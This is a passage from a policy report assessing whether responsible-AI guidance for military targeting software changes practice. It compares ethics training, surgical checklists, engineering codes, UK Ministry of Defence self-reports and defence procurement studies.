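Soldiers may also find it easier to intervene than to report a comrade. Therrien and Messervey studied 2,512 survey responses from Canadian task forces in Afghanistan. Depending on the task force, 73% to 92% of soldiers said they might or would report a comrade to stop the mistreatment of non-combatants, and 85% to 97% said they might or would step in. The American figures on reporting are much lower, but the two armies are not directly comparable because it is easier to say you "might" report someone than that you "would". An armed force that wanted analysts to act on their doubts could give them a button that pauses a strike, as well as a form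 for complaining afterwards.

### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Surgeons have better-known practical guidance, the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. The team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room to confirm details aloud, such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the instrument count.

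Haynes and colleagues introduced a surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world and reported substantially fewer deaths and complications afterwards. Ontario later made surgical checklists mandatory, and Urbach and colleagues found no significant reduction in deaths or complications there.

Many supporters of the checklist blame the way Ontario introduced it. A hospital can have its staff completing a form within weeks, but getting a senior surgeon to stop and listen to a nurse takes longer. If the team fills in the boxes while the surgeon is washing, the record looks the same as it would after a proper pause. The first hospitals to use the checklist had local teams introducing it and researchers interested in the result.

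Ontario's hospitals may also have had less to gain. Some of the original eight were in poor countries, where basic precautions were less consistent, while many Canadian teams probably made most of the checks already. Finally, the first study may have overestimated the benefit. Like the Iraq survey, it compared results before and after without a control group, so other improvements or the staff's awareness of being studied could explain part of the change.

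These explanations have different implications for a defence ministry. If poor introduction was the problem, the ministry should spend more on trainers and less on the document. If Ontario had little room to improve, the best-run targeting cells will benefit least. If the first result was inflated, everyone should expect smaller gains. The two studies cannot show which explanation is correct because the hospitals differed in too many ways, and all three may be partly right.

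In Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of medical studies, printed materials alone slightly improved clinicians' practice. Educational meetings and workshops also had modest effects on average. For both, the effects on practice were clearer than those on patients' health. A PDF on a ministry's website is most like the printed materials, so on this evidence it would have a small effect.

### Codes and toolkits for software engineers

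Many of the people who decide what an analyst sees are software engineers, and their profession has had codes of ethics for decades. McNamara and colleagues tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, affects decisions in software development, and found no detectable effect. Their test used written scenarios, so it is weak evidence about offices where colleagues discuss the code or a manager enforces it. It does suggest that showing engineers a set of principles is not enough to change their decisions.

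Toolkits are supposed to be more practical than codes. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) examined AI-ethics toolkits and found that most treated ethics as technical work for individual practitioners. They called for wider groups to take part, but few explained how to involve them or how to deal with power within an organisation. An engineer might use one of these toolkits to discover that a screen hides the evidence behind a recommendation, and still have no way to delay the software's release.

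Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the AutoPractices toolkit, because it is also meant for officials and commanders, who can delay a release. But the analysis covers only what toolkits contain, not what companies did with them. A company could make up for a toolkit that doesn't discuss power, as Athena AI partly did by naming a person responsible for each risk, or it could ignore excellent advice on the subject.

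### Comparing these cases with a targeting cell

The cases differ in who led the change, how often people repeated the practice, what they learned about their own conduct, who could enforce the practice, and whether anyone could see the results.

| Case | Leadership | Repetition | Feedback | Enforcement | Visible results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics course in Iraq | Unit leaders taught it | One session | Group discussion | Compulsory attendance; military law | Soldiers could see abuse |
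| West Point | Academy instructors | Four years | Cadets' own results not reported | Academy rules and military law | Attitudes surveyed; conduct hard to trace |
| Surgical checklist | Depends on the surgeon | Every operation | Immediate, if the team talks | Mandatory in Ontario | Hospitals count deaths and complications |
| Code of ethics in McNamara's test | None | None | None | None | Decisions in scenarios only |
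| Athena AI | Project team with outside experts | Each milestone and every six months | Reviews of risks and software performance | Legal review of new weapons | No published results for operators |

The influence of leadership carries over fairly well from soldiers to targeting analysts. Analysts, like infantry soldiers, work for someone who sets the pace and decides which questions are welcome. If the commander of the targeting cell taught the course on the software, analysts would at least know that rejecting a target would not count against them. A commander who wants quick approvals has the same influence. The ICRC's *Military Training in International Humanitarian Law* notes that the wishes to protect one's own troops and to gain a military advantage work against restraint, and commanders feel both.

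Targeting software can easily require a short pause before every strike, as the surgical checklist does before every operation. But a surgical team may perform a few operations a day, while an analyst may review dozens of recommendations, which is another reason to reserve the pause for high-risk targets.

Armies are better than hospitals at making people comply, so they can get analysts to attend training and complete forms. But Ontario's experience suggests that this kind of compliance can occur without any measurable benefit. *Towards effective military training in international humanitarian law* (2015) makes the related point that spreading knowledge of the law does not by itself secure compliance with it. An inspector would learn more by observing a shift than by counting completed forms.

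The comparison with surgery does not hold for feedback and visible results. A surgeon whose patient bleeds on the ward hears about it the same day, and the hospital can compare this year's deaths with last year's. An army may be unable to inspect the site of a strike, and the two sides may dispute whether some of the dead were civilians. A hospital also wants every patient to live, whereas an army means to kill some of the people it attacks, so a lower death toll is not automatically a better result. The nearest military equivalent to a complication rate would be the share of strikes that hit something the commander had not approved or killed more civilians than planners had estimated. The army would have to investigate every strike to calculate it.

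The Iraq survey would be hard to repeat with analysts for a different reason. A soldier who kicks a civilian or smashes a door knows it and can admit it on an anonymous form, but an analyst who approves the wrong house usually believes it was the right one. Asking analysts about their mistakes would reveal shortcuts they knowingly took, such as leaving a video unopened, but miss errors they never noticed. To find those, an army needs to plant errors for analysts to catch or get better information about past strikes.

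## Surveys, interviews and audits of militaries and defence companies

Somebody has to decide that the guidance is worth the money before an army can plant errors for its analysts to catch or send them on a better course. Most of the evidence on that decision comes from ministries and companies describing themselves. These self-reports are less reliable than an independent audit would be, but more informative than a chief executive's opinion of what the world should do.

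### Where the AutoPractices toolkit has been used

The clearest recorded use of the toolkit since January 2026 is Bode's presentation to diplomats in June. She led the project, so the presentation publicised the toolkit but doesn't show that anyone adopted its advice. CORDIS lists no armed force, ministry or company that has adopted the toolkit, and no announcement by one is easy to find.

That silence is weak evidence, because an instructor could copy two pages of the toolkit into a course without telling anyone, and armed forces keep much of their targeting training secret. Doctrine and purchasing rules also usually take more than a year to change. To trace the toolkit's influence, researchers could ask the 49 contributors whether their employers had changed a course or contract because of it. They could also search new manuals for its distinctive phrases, such as "tactical patience".

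The University of Southern Denmark's *Governing AI Technologies in Weapon Systems from the Bottom Up* describes an original plan to spread the practices through "multipliers". Some of the necessary contacts exist. Alexander Blanchard of SIPRI contributed significantly to the project's *Map of Practices*. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, his colleagues Goussac and Boulanin (2026) thank him for his help with the study, which the Canadian and Dutch defence ministries funded. SIPRI and the Canadian ministry presented it together at the UN weapons talks in March. Researchers who know the toolkit well therefore talk to officials who buy military equipment, though nobody has shown that any of its 54 sets of practices has reached a contract this way.

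### What seventeen British organisations reported

There is better evidence from Britain about its own rules. The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its mandatory policy on AI, in November 2024. In response, each organisation within the ministry named a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must submit a yearly statement backed by evidence that an auditor could check. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first statements.

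The ministry described its progress as "at a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Several had added the new rules to their existing procedures for checking equipment, while a minority said they were not yet using AI. In every statement, the most serious problem reported was a shortage of qualified people. In some organisations, the senior officer relied on technical experts who helped alongside their main jobs.

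This is evidence that organisations put guidance into their procedures, which is the second link in the chain from toolkit to fewer wrongful attacks. Naming an officer and running a course take more work than endorsing a declaration. But "over half" counts every organisation equally, and the list of seventeen includes the Hydrographic Office and the Oil and Pipeline Agency as well as the Army, the Royal Navy and the Royal Air Force. The nine organisations needed for a majority could include none of the three services. The ministry does not say how many people took the training, or how many of them review targets.

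It also does not say whether any project changed or stopped because of the rules. It concludes that its organisations manage ethical risks in a way "appropriate" to the risks they hold, but this is a self-assessment. The admissions are more believable than the praise because a ministry has little reason to invent a weakness, although reporting a staff shortage could help it argue for a bigger budget.

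An outside inspector could go further by choosing ten projects at random and asking for the evidence behind each statement. For target-recommendation software, the inspector would ask to see the test in which analysts were given wrong recommendations, then sit with analysts during a shift to find out whether they had heard of the policy.

### The ethics panel and Parliament

The UK Ministry of Defence also has an ethics advisory panel, which includes critics as well as people from the armed forces and industry. In December 2025, the panel's advice included publishing case studies of how projects had implemented the AI principles, which were then more than three years old (UK Ministry of Defence, *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting*, 2025). Members wanted the case studies to cover the trade-offs and decision-makers other than the senior officers.

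At least one such account already existed. *Kainos and Dstl partner to implement AI ethical principles in Defence* (2024) describes how Kainos, an IT company, applied the principles with the ministry's research laboratory. The project team worked through scenarios to identify both intended results and unintended but foreseeable consequences. Kainos acknowledged that a team has to repeat this work when new uses appear, including when the software becomes part of a larger system. For example, a team that had assessed a program as a map display would have to repeat the assessment if the program began sending coordinates to a drone. The account shows that a supplier used the principles, but it comes from the supplier and doesn't measure their effect.

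A January 2025 report by the House of Commons Defence Committee on the Ministry of Defence's AI capacity and expertise found a gap between ambition and delivery, according to techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*. That finding doesn't establish whether projects follow the ethical rules, and it could be used to argue for faster purchases as easily as for more testing staff.

Other countries are at an earlier stage. Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 requires lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles, and controls proportionate to the risk. An opinion article on The Cove supports the policy but repeats a criticism that it gives too little detail on implementation. The Australian manuals on targeting and the law of armed conflict, where a commander would look for a procedure, were still under review. The article warns that when commanders have to invent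 a procedure on the spot, a good outcome may depend on luck. Germany's defence ministry was planning binding rules on human control as part of a new AI concept, according to Table.Media's *AI in weapon systems* (2025).

### What companies say they want

StratPost's *Rheinmetall CEO Urges Human Control of AI Weapons* reports that Armin Papperger, chief executive of the German arms manufacturer, used an arms fair near Paris to call for global rules ensuring that people continue to decide when weapons fire. The BBC's *On the warpath* reports a more permissive position from a German manufacturer, which said there was no limit on how autonomous a vehicle that can find and destroy targets could be. That leaves the customer to decide whether the vehicle may fire without a person.

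A company could sincerely hold both views. Global rules would bind its competitors too, so it could add safeguards without losing orders to a firm that left them out. Until such rules exist, it has a commercial reason to sell whatever level of autonomy the customer asks for. Papperger's statement is therefore evidence of what he would accept from governments, but little evidence of what Rheinmetall's engineers build now.

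Sales material reveals more about what companies think buyers want. *Demonstrating the Future of War* (Opinio Juris, 2025) analyses the virtual demonstrations of future battles that defence technology firms publish. In these films, software directs large numbers of expendable autonomous weapons, and fast, precise decisions appear to be the only way to win. The paper argues that companies use the films to claim authority over what future war will be like. Slow human review, such as an analyst spending twenty minutes on drone video, would be hard to fit into such a film, although customers may still ask for it during contract talks.

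Officers' stated attitudes have the same limitation. The West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment seemed to care about test results, but they do not decide how much testing the US Army pays for.

### What a buyer can require

Goussac and Boulanin's study is the main source on how armed forces buy AI. They reviewed policy documents and research, held a closed workshop and interviewed selected officials and other specialists. The method suits their question about why ministries are changing their purchasing rules, but cannot show how common any practice is. They concluded that it "remains difficult to establish" whether countries carry out their promises of responsible AI when they speed up purchases.

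They divide a typical purchase into six phases: the ministry works out what its forces need, writes technical requirements, looks for suppliers, chooses one, manages the contract and reviews the result. Officials can address human control in any phase, but two matter most. They can turn a principle into something a tester can check when they write the requirements. When they sign the contract, they settle what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible if the product fails.

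Suppose two companies are bidding to sell an army target-recommendation software. One spends four extra months testing whether analysts notice wrong recommendations, and redesigns the screen when they don't. If the army scores bids on price and delivery date, this company will probably lose. If the tender instead requires every product to pass the same test with the army's own analysts, both companies have to do this work, and the one that already has may have an advantage.

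Goussac and Boulanin recommend that governments publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, records and test methods. A company that knows the requirements before it starts can design for them, which costs less than changing a finished product.

In a case study of the Australian company Athena AI, Roberson and colleagues noted that responsible innovation can take a lot of time and money, and that companies work to much shorter timescales than universities. A requirement that a large contractor can easily meet might force a start-up out of the competition. A ministry could reduce this problem by paying for the tests itself, which would also give it the results.

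### Buying software that keeps changing

Ministries built their purchasing systems around large machines. Goussac and Boulanin give the example of the F-35 fighter, which the United States conceived in the mid-1990s and first received in 2011. Representatives of Palantir and Anduril, two American defence technology companies, told the British Defence Committee that AI products take weeks or months.

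Apart from the difference in speed, traditional purchasing is designed for an army that knows what it needs at the start and receives a finished product at the end. But developers of AI software keep retraining it on new data, and some suppliers sell it as a service with continual updates, so a test of the version delivered in March may not apply to the one analysts use in June.

Ukraine, the United States and Britain have all tried to buy faster. The table summarises Goussac and Boulanin's accounts of the three.

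| Country | How it speeds up purchases | Target | Legal and ethical check | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Military units buy directly from an online market with over 1,000 products | As fast as the war demands | A reported review before a product receives funding or enters the market | How the review works |
| United States (Replicator initiative, 2023) | An innovation unit buys commercial technology outside the usual federal purchasing rules | Several thousand cheap autonomous systems in 18 to 24 months | Directive 3000.09 and the department's AI principles | How officials apply them on that timetable |
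| United Kingdom (purchasing model of 2024) | Forces receive a basic version early and improve it in use | At most five years for equipment and three for digital projects | Experts challenge assumptions at the start; JSP 936 applies separately | How the model takes account of the AI commitments |

The Ukrainian system probably involves users most closely, since the unit that will operate a drone can choose it. This gives operators some of the influence the AutoPractices team wanted for them, at least over which product they get. But a unit short of artillery has an urgent reason to choose a drone that works under jamming, and little time to investigate how it fails. Ukraine's digital ministry has ruled out proposing regulation of AI in defence because it wants rapid innovation.

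Early delivery of a basic version could help or harm human control. If analysts complain in the first month that the screen hides the drone video, the supplier can fix it in the second, whereas under an older contract they might have waited years. But software can recommend targets without a log of opened files or a button that pauses a strike, so a hurried project might deliver the recommendations first and never fund the rest. Goussac and Boulanin suggest building accountability into every decision point. For this software, that could mean having a named official confirm after each update that the checks still work.

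### Test results that stay with the supplier

A buyer can enforce a requirement only if it can check whether the product meets it. When a company develops the software, it has the training data, the failed tests and the engineers who understand them. CETaS (2024), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, warned that outsourcing can reduce direct oversight of design and development. A system may then fall short of the legal, ethical or performance standards its user needs.

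The centre's remedy was the system card template, which a supplier fills in to document the system's legal position, supply chain, performance and security. The template fills about eight pages of CETaS's *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024). It was written for national security bodies in general, so armed forces would have to add questions about targeting. It is short enough for an official to read, but the official still needs somebody who can tell whether the supplier's answers are good or vague.

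Such people are scarce. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) studied the supply of and demand for independent checks on AI in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* lists the obstacles they identified. Companies that offer checks face skills gaps, unclear regulatory guidance and a lack of long-term funding. Buyers are confused about what is on offer, have trouble sharing information, and face cultural resistance and slow purchasing. These obstacles reinforce each other, because buyers cannot order checks they don't understand, and companies will not train specialists for orders that may never come.

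The other techUK article cites CETaS research that found people in the sector still treat such checks as a barrier to speed. The article argues that early checks allow rapid deployment, because a buyer who cannot describe how a system fails has to rely on the seller. The argument is reasonable, though techUK represents technology companies, some of which could profit from more testing.

Better contracts would help. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* calls for terms that secure the buyer's rights to data and provide for checks throughout a system's life, which standard defence contracts lack. The UK Ministry of Defence reported the same difficulty among its own organisations, which wanted more consistent contract terms and more specialists. They warned that without these, teams would duplicate work and frustrate suppliers. The ministry also praised some suppliers as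 exceptionally conscientious, but a buyer without its own testers would struggle to tell them from suppliers that only write good documents.

In November 2025, the ministry began a trial of its AI Model Arena, a platform built with the British company Advai. It compares models on performance, reliability, robustness and security, which gives the ministry results that do not come from the seller. However, as Goussac and Boulanin describe it, the platform evaluates the model without an analyst using it. A model could score well and still have a screen that leads people to approve its few mistakes.

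### Who can stop a purchase

Britain's senior officers for responsible AI each make sure that their organisation has suitable procedures. They do not test or certify systems, and they are not responsible for checking individual systems or vetoing dangerous ones. Project staff manage most risks at the lowest appropriate level and pass serious ones upwards. New, risky or contentious AI may need approval from very senior officials or a minister.

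Under this arrangement, ministers do not have to review routine software such as office chatbots. However, the first decision on whether target-recommendation software is contentious may fall to a manager whose deadline depends on the answer. The American reviews of autonomous weapons have the same weakness, since they depend on how a programme classifies its weapon.

Officials also have to justify delays more often than purchases. If a manager buys software on time and analysts later approve a wrong target, investigators may blame the analysts, the intelligence or the enemy's use of civilian buildings. If the manager holds the software back for three months and soldiers die in a rocket attack during that time, the link between the delay and the deaths looks much clearer. A rule requiring a test before delivery protects a cautious manager, who can say the delay was compulsory.

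### Changes in staff and policy in 2025 and 2026

Britain has added people to oversee military AI, but their workload is also set to grow. In its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the government promised to double investment in autonomous systems and to create a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would cut the time from detecting a target to striking it from hours to minutes. According to CSIS, the government has set aside £1.6 billion for defence innovation up to 2030 and wants to spend a tenth of the equipment budget on novel technology. The senior officers and their part-time helpers will have to keep up with this expansion, and the ministry has already identified their lack of specialists as its biggest problem.

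American support for responsible AI has become less certain. In 2022, the Pentagon's plan for carrying out its AI principles called for a toolkit for buyers and for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and what happens if a system cannot be used in line with the principles. CSIS now recommends something similar for Britain. The department's "AI-first" strategy of January 2026 and the White House memorandum of June do not necessarily end the 2022 work, but officials who want independent testing now have to defend it to leaders who have made speed a priority.

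Suppliers can also set limits by refusing to sell for certain purposes or by restricting use in the contract. In February 2026, the Pentagon and the American company Anthropic had a dispute over Anthropic's AI model, Claude. *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence* (Delaporte, 2026) cites the dispute to illustrate where the ethical frontier of military AI now lies.

A supplier's limits on how its software is used could protect people whom the customer's own rules do not, but that protection is easily lost. The armed forces can turn to another company, and the June memorandum requires agencies to prevent suppliers from disabling software that troops depend on. A company that objects to a use therefore has most influence before it signs the contract. One can also reasonably object to relying on companies at all, because voters can remove a government that sets bad rules for its armed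 forces but have no such power over a software firm.

### Whether voluntary guidance leads to binding rules

Supporters of voluntary guidance can cite Britain, where the defence ministry published ethical principles in 2022, turned them into mandatory policy in 2024 and had officers and training courses in place by 2025. Officials worked from the principles when they wrote the rules. But this is only one country, and the ministry wrote both documents itself, so the case doesn't show that an outside toolkit would have the same effect.

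The British ministry reported early success with officers in individual units who pass on guidance and report AI incidents, and noted that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, had recommended the same arrangement. It is unclear whether the recommendation led to the practice. Goussac and Boulanin want governments to discuss purchasing at international talks because each ministry is now working out the same problems alone, without a shared vocabulary. A common set of tested practices would also give treaty negotiators something concrete to write down.

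Guidance could also influence how lawyers interpret existing law. Bode told diplomats in June that participants in the international debate were beginning to treat a sufficient capacity for human agency as a possible condition for complying with humanitarian law. If governments accepted that, legal advisers would need to know what "sufficient" meant for an analyst with a queue of targets, and practices that many armed forces already followed would be an obvious guide.

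Critics think that governments adopt the language of responsible AI to avoid rules. *Meaningful human control and complex human-machine assemblages* describes "responsible AI in the military domain" as rhetoric that major powers, armed forces and the arms industry resort to when people criticise autonomous weapons. On this view, the rhetoric distracts from the question of whether people can have real control at all when they can only press a green or red button at the last second.

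Part of this criticism applies to the Replicator initiative. The Pentagon emphasised that the programme complied with its directive and ethical principles, but Goussac and Boulanin found no public explanation of how officials would carry out thorough reviews on such a short timetable. The Pentagon could answer public concerns by citing its guidance, whether or not anyone had applied it. Ukraine similarly affirms international norms while declining to regulate military AI, though it has stronger reasons for haste than most countries because it is fighting an invasion.

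Critics would need to know what governments would have done without guidance to show that it replaces binding rules. The United States sponsored a voluntary declaration and opposed a treaty, which looks like replacement, but it might have opposed the treaty anyway. Britain's mandatory policy is a counterexample within one ministry, though that ministry can rewrite it at any time. Binding rules also don't guarantee much by themselves. The American law requiring a human decision before missile defences fire did little to help the Patriot crews, and a voluntary test that the army actually ran might have helped more.

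Ministries could settle some of this argument by reporting each year how many AI purchases they had delayed, changed or refused because operators could not check the system's output. They could do this without naming the systems. A ministry that had bought fifty systems and never asked for a change would have to explain whether its suppliers were unusually good or its reviewers were not checking properly.
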